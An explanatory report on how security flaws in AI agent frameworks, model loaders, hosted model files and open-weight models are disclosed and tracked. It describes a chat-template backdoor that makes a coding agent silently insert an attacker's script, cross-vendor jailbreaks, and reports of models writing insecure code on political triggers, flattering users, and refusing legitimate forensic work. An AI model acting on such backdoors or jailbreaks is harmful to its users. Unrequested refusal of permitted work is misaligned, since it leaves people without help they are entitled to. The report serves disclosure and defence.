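On the second route, the NVD copies the CVE record, and NIST's staff may add a standard product name, which many company scanners need. The EU Vulnerability Database, which ENISA opened in May 2025 as the EU's NIS2 directive required, also draws on the CVE list. The database gives each flaw an EUVD number alongside any CVE ID. It can add information from European response teams, but a gap in the CVE record will probably carry over unless someone fills it.

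| Missing or wrong | What breaks |
|---|---|
| CVE ID | Tools that track only CVE IDs do not show the flaw |
| NVD product name | Scanners that match on this name cannot link the record to installed software |
| Registry package name | Dependabot and tools that use OSV data cannot find the affected package |
| Version range | Users of vulnerable versions get no alert, or users of safe ones get a false alarm |
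| GitHub review | Dependabot sends no alert |
| Severity score | Teams that sort by severity may overlook the flaw |
| The scanner company's own check | The scanner does not look for the flaw |

Maintainers can prevent some of these failures. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) recommends that they list every affected package separately under its registry name, which may differ from the project's name. If an advisory lists only "foo", a curator has to work out whether that means the npm package, a Python package or something unrelated.

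Some agent frameworks are not in a registry that GitHub supports, for example because people install them by copying the repository. Their maintainers can still get CVE IDs from GitHub, but Dependabot has no package to match against the advisory. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports that about half of the CVE records GitHub published in 2025 (1,480 of 2,903) were for software outside the supported registries.

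### What NIST stopped doing in April 2026

The NVD route became less reliable on 15 April 2026, when NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse every CVE record. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST analysed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

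NIST now gives priority to three groups of flaws, which The Hacker News (2026) lists:

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which NIST aims to analyse within one business day, according to ITPro
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software" as Executive Order 14028 defines it, such as software that runs with elevated privileges or controls access to data

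Other records still appear in the NVD, but NIST labels them as not scheduled for immediate analysis. NIST also set aside its backlog, which had been growing since early 2024. It moved all unanalysed records with an NVD date before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category and will return to them only as resources allow. None of these records covered a flaw in CISA's catalogue.

NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one, and it re-examines an edited record only if it knows that the edit materially affects its analysis. NIST concedes that the criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE", and anyone can email the NVD to request analysis of a particular flaw.

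An agent framework can easily fall outside all three groups. CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has tried to exploit it, so the NVD may not add the product name until after attacks begin. Federal agencies are unlikely to be running a volunteer project that became popular last month. An agent that runs commands with its owner's privileges seems to fit the definition of critical software, the third group, but NIST drew up those categories in 2021 with products such as operating systems, browsers and backup tools in mind. A maintainer could email NIST to make the case for an agent, but it is probably quicker to ask the CNA to put the affected versions, severity and product name in the CVE record, which leaves less for NIST to add.

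### GitHub's unreviewed advisories

In *A Glimpse of Vulnerability Disclosure Behaviors and Practices Using GitHub Projects*, Ayala, Tung and Garcia found 201,687 advisories awaiting GitHub's review in November 2023 and 213,594 in April 2024. GitHub was reviewing an average of 5.89 a day. They calculated that at that rate it would need about 95 years to clear the November backlog, even if no more arrived. In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) counted 288,604 advisories in August 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563 (8.2%).

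These figures make the problem look worse than it is. GitHub automatically copied all 265,041 unreviewed advisories in the second study from the NVD, which covers every kind of software. According to GitHub, curators have already looked at most of the unreviewed advisories and found that they affect no package in a supported registry. GitHub may never review those, so the 95-year estimate is based mostly on advisories that aren't waiting for review.

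Segal and colleagues' findings on delay are more useful. For advisories published after June 2022, the median time from the release of a fix to GitHub's review was 2 days if the maintainer had published the advisory on GitHub and 28 days if the advisory came from the NVD.

The researchers also built a simple model of the average wait, which is much longer than the median because some advisories waited for years. Every advisory spends about 50 days in GitHub's queue, and those that appear first in the NVD take about 167 days to reach that queue. In the data, 47.4% took this slower route, so the average was 50 + 0.474 × 167, or about 129 days. If only 10% did, the average would fall to about 67 days. Maintainers therefore have a good reason to publish the advisory on GitHub instead of leaving someone else to request a CVE ID.

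In the model, GitHub also completes 3.433 reviews a day while 3.413 advisories arrive. With so little spare capacity, a 1% rise in arrivals would make the queue grow without limit. The researchers chose the review rate to reproduce the waits they observed, so it does not measure how many reviews GitHub's staff can complete. Arrivals did rise soon afterwards, by far more than 1%. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found 10,492 reviewed advisories from 2026 by 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years.

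Reviews have slowed as a result. Maintainers published about 650 advisories a week on their projects' pages at the start of 2026, and later more than 5,000 a week. GitHub reviewed a record 1,560 advisories for its database in May, but processing had slowed since mid-April, to about a week and then to several weeks for a meaningful share of advisories. Neither study's count of unreviewed advisories would show this delay, because an advisory can be on a project's page before it enters the database. Gooding notes that Gamblin's tracker had to collect some OpenClaw advisories from the project's page for this reason.

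### Flowise: seven months from fix to attack

Flowise is an open-source tool for building agents by dragging and connecting components on a screen. One component links an agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Flowise passed the user's connection settings to a JavaScript function that runs its input as code, so an attacker could put commands in the settings and run them on the server. The attacker needed only an API token, or no credentials if the owner had not set up authentication. The flaw, CVE-2025-59528, has a severity score of 10 out of 10. Version 3.0.6 fixed it by reading the settings as plain data.

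The early steps went quickly. A Flowise maintainer published the advisory on 13 September 2025, according to SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution*. GitHub reviewed it and added it to its database on 15 September, according to the copy in GCVE's *GHSA-3GCM-F6QX-FF7P* (2025). NVD received the CVE record from GitHub on 22 September, as the change history in its *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) shows.

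The first known attacks came almost seven months after the fix. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* quotes an April 2026 post in which VulnCheck said its Canary network of decoy systems had begun detecting "first-time exploitation" early that morning. The activity seemed to come from a single address on the Starlink satellite network. VulnCheck counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise installations on the public internet, but SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs* says nobody knew how many were running a vulnerable version.

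Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck pointed out that defenders had had more than six months to patch. But the warning had defects that may have kept it from some of the operators still running the old version.

GitHub's advisory lists 3.0.5 as the only affected version, while SonicWall says the flaw goes back to 2.2.7-patch.1. If SonicWall is right, a tool that relies on GitHub's data would not alert someone running 3.0.4 to the flaw. The advisory also contained a complete attack command, so anyone who read it could try the attack from the day it was published.

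A related flaw in the same component had no published CVE record for nine months after its advisory, so a tool that tracked only CVE IDs would have missed it during that time. GitLab's *GHSA-6933-jpx5-q87q* (2025) dates the advisory to 15 September 2025, and VulnCheck published the CVE record on 25 June 2026, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-71336* (2026). Version 3.0.6 fixed this flaw as well, so operators who had updated for the first one were already protected.

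Disclosure therefore mostly worked, and the larger failure probably came afterwards, when warnings did not reach operators or operators did not act on them. It is impossible to say how much of this was negligence without knowing how many installations were out of date and how many of their owners had received an alert. Flowise's defaults also made the danger worse, because a standard installation required no login unless the owner set a username and password. Leaving such a server open to the internet is unwise even after one flaw has been patched.

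CIRCL's *CVE-2025-59528* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of exploited flaws, dates the flaw's exploitation to 10 April. CISA counts attacks on decoys as exploitation, but the CIRCL entry, recorded in June, noted that the flaw was still not in CISA's catalogue. The flaw therefore did not yet qualify for NIST's fastest analysis.

### How many AI flaws attackers use

Unlike Flowise's, most flaws in AI tools are not known to have been exploited. Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks, tracked more than 1,250 CVE records for products from 50 AI suppliers. It found evidence of exploitation for 4.2%, or about 50 flaws, and presents this as a correction to alarming headlines about AI.

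The share under real attack may be lower still, because Expel's evidence includes published demonstrations and changes in Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) scores, which estimate the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It could also be higher, because Expel can count only detected attacks, and many personal agents run on home computers that no security team watches. Expel's figures are also inconsistent. It gives LangChain, a framework for building AI applications, 82 tracked records in one place and 55 in another. The 4.2% is therefore only a rough indication that attackers target few of these flaws.

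Flaws with high severity ratings can differ widely in how likely attackers are to exploit them. Expel gives the Flowise flaw an EPSS score, which estimates that likelihood, of about 90%, while OpenClaw's one-click flaw, CVE-2026-25253, scores 8%. Attackers took 20 hours to exploit Langflow after its advisory and almost seven months to start on Flowise. An administrator can leave most AI flaws for the next routine update, but should not assume that a flaw is harmless because it has gone a few months without a known attack.

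Expel also checked whether three widely used scanners, from Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, had published identifiers for the riskiest flaws in ten AI products. Coverage was complete for Langflow and for Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer, but only 44% for OpenClaw, 33% for Flowise and 22% for Hugging Face. Each percentage is based on only three to six flaws. The real coverage may be better, because Qualys rarely makes its identifiers public and Expel looked at only one family of Tenable's checks, but a clean scan is still poor evidence that an agent framework is safe.

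### How invented flaws got CVE IDs

Scanners can also warn about flaws that do not exist. JFrog found that 54 of the 55 CVEs in one GitHub account's batch were invented, many of them against SQLite, a small database engine built into other programs. Berger (2026) explains in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, published on 30 July, how the firm examined six of them. JFrog built the official SQLite releases in isolated containers, compared the cited code with the real source, and ran each advisory's supposed attack with a tool that detects memory errors.

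None of the attacks worked. One advisory placed the flaw in a function that SQLite's developers added in 2025, long after releasing the supposedly affected version. Another cited line 3,575 of a file that had 2,706 lines. A third described a fix in version 3.51.3, but the relevant file had not changed in that release. Berger also ran the advisories through an AI-text detector, which is much weaker evidence than the missing code.

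The batch got through because nobody had to reproduce the reported flaws. Anyone can request a CVE ID through MITRE's public form, which does not verify identity, and can propose a severity score along with the description. Later reviews made the records look more credible. The NVD showed some of the flaws as critical, CISA's reviewers agreed, and Red Hat scored one of them 10 out of 10 before lowering it to 7.6. Coopersmith (2026) says in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that most CNAs that number flaws in other people's products operate "on the honor system". They trust the requester because they often lack the money, software or technical details to check the claims themselves.

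MITRE did not contact SQLite's developers, according to project leader Richard Hipp in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026). Hipp learned of the records from outside security analysts. Whether or not the rules required it, asking the developers would have been an easy check, since they would have known at once that the function did not exist.

Such records waste administrators' time. They could also mislead an AI agent assigned to fix vulnerabilities automatically, which Berger warns might try to patch code that isn't there and make unnecessary changes.

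### Getting a false record removed

Someone who thinks a record is wrong should send evidence to the CNA that assigned the ID. If the CNA refuses to act, they can appeal to its Root. The CNA can correct the record, or mark it as disputed when people disagree about whether some real behaviour counts as a vulnerability. If there was never a vulnerability, the CNA should reject the record. A rejected ID stays on the CVE list with a notice, so nobody can reuse it for another flaw.

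Hipp complained that MITRE would take a CVE from anybody without validation but demanded validation before removing one. By Coopersmith's account, MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, two days after Hipp's first public complaint and one day after JFrog's analysis. Hipp credits the quick response to pressure from others, saying of MITRE and his own project that "they ignore what we say". A small agent project with an invented CVE might not find a security company willing to take up its case. The one real bug in the batch may also have lost its ID, at least for a time, because everything was rejected at once.

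SQLite could control its own CVE IDs by becoming a CNA. When someone suggested this, Hipp looked at the instructions and replied, "Yikes, that's a lot of process."

Other databases and scanners may keep their copies of a record after the CNA rejects it. JFrog reported its findings separately to GitHub, Red Hat and the NVD, and a maintainer in that position should do the same.

### What a user of an agent framework should check

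1. **Find the exact version and package name.** Include any former names, since some OpenClaw records still use "clawdbot".

2. **Follow the project's own security page.** GitHub lets users subscribe to a repository's security alerts. These do not depend on a CVE ID, NIST's analysis or GitHub's review.

3. **Search OSV or the GitHub Advisory Database as well as the CVE list.** If two sources give different version ranges, assume that the wider one is correct until the maintainer says otherwise.

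4. **Install the newest supported release, which may be well past the first one that fixed the flaw.** Flowise 3.0.6 is no longer enough. GitLab's *GHSA-m99r-2hxc-cp3q* (2026) describes three ways around its MCP restrictions that attackers could combine to run commands, and the fix is in 3.1.2.

5. **Look for confirmation of an alarming record.** Good signs are an acknowledgement from the maintainer, a link to the code change, and a cited function that exists in the installed version. If the project is abandoned, a missing acknowledgement means little, and somebody has to test the claim in an isolated copy.

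6. **Read the conditions for an attack.** SQLite says that past flaws required an attacker to run their own database commands or supply a malicious database file, and that few applications allow either. An agent might allow both, if its model writes database queries or opens files that strangers send.

7. **Check who can reach the agent.** Turn on authentication and take the agent off the public internet if it does not need to be there. If a vulnerable version was exposed, replace every password and API key it could read, because an update does not take back what an intruder has already copied.

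## Flaws in model files, the software that loads them and the sites that host them

An agent framework has maintainers and version numbers, so users can learn from an advisory what to replace. A downloaded model is harder to deal with because it is a bundle of parts that different people may have made. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these bundles, says it hosts more than two million models. A loader is the software that opens them on a user's machine.

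| Part | What it does | Who can fix a fault in it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the numbers learned in training | The developer, by publishing new weights |
| Configuration | Tells the loader what kind of model to build | The uploader, or the loader's maintainers if the loader trusts a field it should ignore |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the units the model reads | The uploader, or the loader's maintainers if bad data can corrupt the loader's memory |
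| Chat template | Arranges a conversation in the format the model expects | Whoever packaged the file |
| Custom code | Runs models that the loader does not support by itself | The uploader |

People other than the developer often upload a model's files. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that developers usually release full-size weights, and volunteers then make the compressed versions that people run at home. Most of these versions use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer data and chat template into one file. Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026.

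A finder can decide where to send a report by asking what would stop the attack. If an updated loader could open the same file safely, the loader is at fault and the flaw can have a CVE ID, since these IDs are assigned to flaws in software. If the file was designed to do harm, the finder should ask the site hosting it to remove it.

### When the loader is at fault

Many models built with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, are stored as pickle files. Pickle is a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, so opening a pickle file can run code. PyTorch's loading option `weights_only=True` is meant to prevent this. The documentation treated the option as safe, according to the advisory text in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, but Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could still run commands. GitHub assigned the CVE ID, and OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists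 a severity of 9.3 and a fix in version 2.6.0. Updating PyTorch protects users from files that exploit this flaw, including ones nobody has discovered yet, which is a good reason to assign a CVE ID to the loader's flaw instead of to each file.

A 2026 flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's loading library, was similar. Transformers runs custom code from a model's repository only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes how one field in a model's configuration file could make the library download and run a stranger's code even without that setting. The attack worked only if the user had installed the optional `kernels` package.

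Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February to huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, where a triage bot closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024. The firm then filed a private GitHub advisory. A maintainer warned that the advisory might not have alerted the right people, so the firm also emailed Hugging Face's security team. Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March, and the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one item among routine fixes. The record for CVE-2026-4372 did not appear until 24 May, 81 days after the release. Almost three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations.

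Pluto Security counts 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions before the fix. The number of exposed machines was probably far smaller, because the `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

The same setting has also failed in other loaders. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) describes two files in vLLM, a program for running models on servers, that enabled remote code even when the user had refused it. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* describes a flaw in Diffusers, a library for image models, where the check could examine one repository while the code came from another. These are clearly vulnerabilities, because the software offered a security setting that did not work. Pluto Security sensibly recommends loading models in an isolated process without passwords or keys, whatever the settings.

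Responsibility is less clear in llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF models on ordinary computers. In 2025, a flaw that let a malicious model's vocabulary overflow the program's memory received a CVE ID. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) places the fault in the code that reads the vocabulary, where the maintainers fixed it. In January 2026 the project adopted a change by ngxson (2026) that narrowed what it considers a vulnerability. The policy in llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* covers the folder that contained the flaw, but it excludes everything in its advice on safe use, including the risks of untrusted models. Someone who found a similar flaw could therefore reasonably read the policy as either covering or excluding it.

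Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, report ten more vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. They could not complete the disclosure process with its maintainers, so VulnCheck assigned the CVE IDs. When they checked on 1 June, five of the ten still had no fix. Users can learn of such flaws through IDs from an outside CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), but they still have no patch to install.

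### When the upload is malicious

On 7 May 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The uploader had copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and added instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that Hugging Face confirmed the repository had broken its terms of service and removed it.

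There was no vulnerability to assign a CVE number to. PyTorch and Transformers had not failed, OpenAI's model was unaffected, and no version of the fake was safe to install. An administrator who relies on CVE records would therefore not learn from them that an employee had downloaded the file. HiddenLayer published its own advisory, which told anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it.

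One malicious repository showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours and was the top trending item on its hosting site. Pluto Security cites the download count as evidence of how far a malicious model can spread, but HiddenLayer considers it almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns. Download counts are therefore poor evidence of how many people were harmed or whether a model is safe.

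HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account that used nearly the same script. A finder who reports one malicious upload should search for others with the same files or web addresses, because removing one leaves the others online.

### When the scanner is at fault

PickleScan is an open-source tool that scans pickle files for dangerous instructions. Hugging Face contributes to it and uses it to check uploads. If PickleScan misses a malicious file, the host should remove the file, and PickleScan's maintainers may also have a vulnerability to fix.

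In 2025 Sonatype, a software security company, reported four ways around PickleScan, and version 0.0.23 addressed all of them. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more. In one, an attacker gave a pickle file an extension that PyTorch uses, such as `.bin`, and PickleScan treated the file as a different type and missed its contents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*. JFrog called the three flaws "zero-day" in December, but its *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025) had already listed 0.0.31 as the fixed version for the file-extension flaw in September.

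MITRE's *PickleScan Security Bypass Using Misleading File Extension* (2025) shows that JFrog itself assigned the CVE ID for the extension flaw. Sonatype also assigned the ID for at least one of its own findings. Both companies sell security scanning, so they have an interest in finding faults in PickleScan, a free alternative. The extension flaw is still a convincing vulnerability, because it is a specific coding mistake that anyone can reproduce and the maintainers can correct.

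One of Sonatype's findings is harder to classify. MITRE's *picklescan* (2025) gives its cause as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, so PickleScan did not recognise one of the many Python functions an attacker can misuse. Sonatype added another flaw of the same type to its database in December 2025. Under the rule on imperfect detection, a CNA could refuse an ID for the next function found to be missing from the list. PickleScan's maintainers would still need the report, and so would Hugging Face if attackers were already using the gap.

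### The dispute over chat templates

A chat template is a small program that the loader runs each time a user sends a message. It normally adds markers showing which text came from the user and which came from the system. An attacker can download a legitimate GGUF file, add a few lines to its template and upload the result under a similar name. When a user types a phrase the attacker chose, the template inserts a hidden instruction before the operator's instructions. Unlike a backdoor learned in training, this one leaves the weights unchanged.

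Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models. The trigger phrase reduced average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%, and the models showed no measurable change without it. In a demonstration, the phrase "make it production ready" led a coding agent to add an attacker's script to a web page without mentioning it. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the poisoned files the researchers uploaded.

Ariel Fogel of the security firm Pillar had first reported the problem in 2025. Fogel also found that Hugging Face displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a poisoned one in the files people were more likely to download. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes how two companies responded. Pillar wrote to Hugging Face on 6 June, and a week later Hugging Face replied that the issue concerned how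 its site displays templates and was not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models locally, replied on 20 June, the day it received the report, that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones.

Both companies' position on the template itself was reasonable. An earlier flaw, CVE-2024-34359, let a template run commands on the user's computer through the loader llama-cpp-python, and the maintainers fixed it by restricting what templates could do. That fix does not stop a poisoned template, which uses only ordinary features that loaders have to support. Whoever finds one should report the file to the site hosting it, and a CNA might also give the poisoned copy a CVE ID as a tampered product.

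The replies are less convincing about what users could check. According to Fogel, LM Studio's model browser did not show templates, and the program loaded them automatically. Users who accepted responsibility for reviewing a model could not review its template in LM Studio, and they might have reviewed the wrong one on Hugging Face. Only the two companies could fix those displays, whether or not the problem qualified as a vulnerability. Fogel and colleagues write that neither had committed to a fix by the time of their 2026 paper.

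Attackers do not seem to use the technique much. In January 2026 James Hodgkinson of Splunk, a data-analysis company, examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face and found none malicious. Hodgkinson reduced the data to roughly 50 unique templates in *Trust at Inference Time*, but Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 in April, so the survey may have missed some. *Canary*, an undated audit, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models, or about one in 7,700, but that number needs independent confirmation.

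Users can check a template by comparing it line by line with the developer's original, and Fogel and colleagues have released a tool for this. The tool also flags harmless changes, such as a company's own safety instructions, so someone still has to read the differences.

### What a hosting site can and cannot do

Hugging Face scans every file whenever an uploader changes a repository. If a scan finds something unsafe, the site warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The site also shows results from two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside a model is not always malicious, so for some files a warning makes more sense than automatic deletion. A file with no scan badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing warning does not mean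 the file is safe.

Scanning at upload can also miss commands that a script fetches when it runs. The script in the fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from a public website, so the attacker could change what the script did without editing the repository or triggering a new scan.

Under Hugging Face's content policy, malicious code is grounds for immediate action, according to a copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. For less clear cases, an older Hugging Face page lists milder steps, such as making a model less visible, asking the owner to make it private, or requiring people to request access.

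Finders can report a problem to Hugging Face publicly or by email. The more obvious route, the "Report the repository" button, opens a public discussion, as Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains. This can warn other users, but it also alerts the uploader and reveals any technique described in the report. For malware, a scanner bypass or a flaw in the site, the finder should email security@huggingface.co. Hugging Face still gave this address for security questions in July 2026 and also uses it for enquiries about its bug bounty. Once the company has acted, a public discussion can do no harm and may help people who have the file.

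A host can remove a page within hours, but it cannot recall copies on people's computers, in company archives or on other sites. It could email users who downloaded the file while logged in, but many people download public models without an account. Removing the page may also remove the place where users would look for a warning. HiddenLayer published the fingerprints (hashes) of the malicious scripts so that people could search for copies. A fingerprint matches only an identical file, so an attacker can avoid a match by changing a single character.

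### What safer formats and signatures settle

The safetensors format is designed to store weights without the executable instructions that pickle allows. Hugging Face says the security firm Trail of Bits has audited it. If every model used safetensors, PickleScan would be largely unnecessary. But the format does not protect the other parts of the bundle. The Transformers attack came through the configuration file, so it did not depend on the format of the weights. GGUF does not use pickle either, yet a malicious GGUF vocabulary could overflow llama.cpp's memory. NVIDIA's advice to convert models to a safer format therefore addresses code hidden in weights but does not fix the loader's other flaws.

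A digital signature lets users check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. If Microsoft signed every part of a model, including the template, a user could detect an altered copy still labeled as Microsoft's. Fogel and colleagues found that people currently redistribute GGUF files without signatures or records of where they came from.

Signing models, like assigning responsibility for them, is difficult because people other than the developer modify them. Compressing a model creates a new file, so the developer's signature no longer matches it. The volunteer who compressed it can sign the new version, but users then have to decide whether to trust that volunteer. An attacker can also validly sign a malicious model under their own name, so a signature cannot show that a model is safe. It would still give a finder somebody to contact and help a host find the signer's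 other uploads.

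## Flaws in how an open-weight model behaves

A signed model from a known developer can behave badly even when it is stored in a safe format and opened with a fully patched loader. An attacker may get past its refusals with a jailbreak, someone may have planted a trigger during training, or the model may repeat private data it memorised. Updating the loader doesn't fix these flaws, because they come from the weights.

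### Who should receive the report

The finder first needs to know which version introduced the fault, which they can check by running the developer's original release and their downloaded copy with the same prompts and settings. If both show the fault, the report should go to the developer. If only the copy does, it should go to whoever retrained or compressed it, and to the hosting site if that person doesn't answer.

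People normally report a jailbreak through the developer's safety channel, but the developer may not have one. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies with AI products. Of these, 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Three companies explicitly accepted reports of jailbreaks and eight excluded them. Six accepted reports of data poisoning and one excluded them, while four accepted reports of data leakage and two excluded them. The numbers are small, but they suggest that companies are more likely to accept a report of data poisoning or data leakage than a report of a jailbreak.

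Some of the companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws are weaker for open weights. Meta excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", but running the same weights file with the same settings removes most of the randomness. OpenAI's reason, that such problems "cannot be fixed directly", is stronger, however, for weights that people have already downloaded.

Someone who finds a trigger for harmful behaviour in a model may not know who planted it, or whether anyone did. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. This could be a deliberate backdoor or a side effect of training the model to follow political rules. The finder should report what triggers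 the behaviour and how often, without assuming a motive. If they suspect the developer, they can go to CERT/CC or a national response team first.

When a model leaks training data, the person the data belongs to can often limit the harm without any change to the model. The owner of a leaked password, for example, can change it and should be told about the leak before anyone else. A patient whose medical record leaks has no such remedy. In that case, the developer and the hosting site can only withdraw the model file and hope that few people have copied it.

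### Why a new version does not fix the old one

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working.

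People also build new models from the old weights, and these may inherit the fault. Retraining can remove it, leave it unchanged or make it worse, so each derivative has to be tested separately. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for how well open-weight models resist modification, suggests that results for one version are a poor guide to another. Base models and their further-trained versions seemed to differ in resistance, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3.

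A developer can release a filter alongside the weights, but users can switch it off. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models that people have modified for this purpose. Some users have good reasons to want fewer refusals. F5 Labs, a security company's research team, reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, the hosted models it tried first refused to help with the forensic work. Hugging Face instead analysed the logs on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

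A report is most useful before a model's weights are released, because the release can't be undone. Casper and colleagues discuss staged releases, in which a developer gives limited access first and watches for problems. Developers can also filter the training data to keep a model from learning much about an entire scientific field, such as the biology relevant to weapons, and the effect can last even if someone later tampers with the model. Filtering seems to work less well for simpler tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, so it is unlikely to end jailbreaks.

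### CERT/CC's note on two shared jailbreaks

The best-documented attempt to coordinate disclosure of this kind of flaw is VU#667211, which CERT/CC published as *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Two people each reported a jailbreak that worked on many companies' models with almost the same wording. One jailbreak affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The other affected all of these except Meta AI.

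CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, for Grok, on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April and last revised it on 29 April. The first five companies had 50 days' notice before publication, slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45, but X had 17. CERT/CC names Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no notification date for Microsoft.

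DeepSeek's reply of 27 March is the only company statement in the note. The example sent to DeepSeek apparently showed the model revealing its system prompt and "internal parameters". DeepSeek said the model had made these up, so nothing had leaked, and called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability". It promised to keep improving the model's protections.

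The CERT/CC note is inconsistent about who was affected and how they responded. The main text lists DeepSeek as affected by both jailbreaks, but its status is "Not Affected" for the first and "Unknown" for the second. This probably reflects DeepSeek's view that a jailbreak is not a vulnerability. CERT/CC also writes that "various" companies provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it records receiving no statement from the other six companies it notified.

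Coordination still allowed seven companies to receive the reports through one intermediary, and the public learned that the weakness was shared. If the companies did change their services, their users benefited without having to do anything.

People running downloaded weights got much less help. The note does not say which versions of DeepSeek's, Meta's or Mistral's models are vulnerable, and its only remedy is the change to the companies' services, which does not fix copies on other people's servers. CERT/CC's machine-readable file is even less helpful. It lists only one product, "DeepSeek Products", and marks it as not affected by the first jailbreak. CERT/CC warns that these files mainly identify companies, not products. It recorded no CVE ID.

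The CERT/CC note format suits a hosted model better, because the vendor controls every copy. Another note, VU#733789, covers a jailbreak of only OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o.

### Where developers of open weights take reports

In December 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, which covers 13 companies. CRFM's researchers wrote the entries for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral themselves. The table combines CRFM's findings with the companies' own pages and policies that Piao and colleagues collected up to August 2025.

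| Developer | Where to report | Rules for flaws in model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | security@deepseek.com | No published scope, response time or publication policy |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | No channel found | No policy found |
| Mistral | No vulnerability channel found; support@mistral.ai takes reports of illegal content | Terms prohibit vulnerability testing |
| Meta | Bug bounty | Covers AI products; excludes problems that cannot be reproduced consistently |
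| Google | Bug bounty, with a separate programme for abuse | Excludes jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session |
| OpenAI | Bug bounty, with other channels for model safety | Excludes jailbreaks from the bounty |

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found a "report a vulnerability" button that leads to a DeepSeek address, but no explanation of what happens to a report. CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* found no disclosure process, bounty or legal protection for researchers who test Qwen 3, though Alibaba may have a general security contact that would pass a report on.

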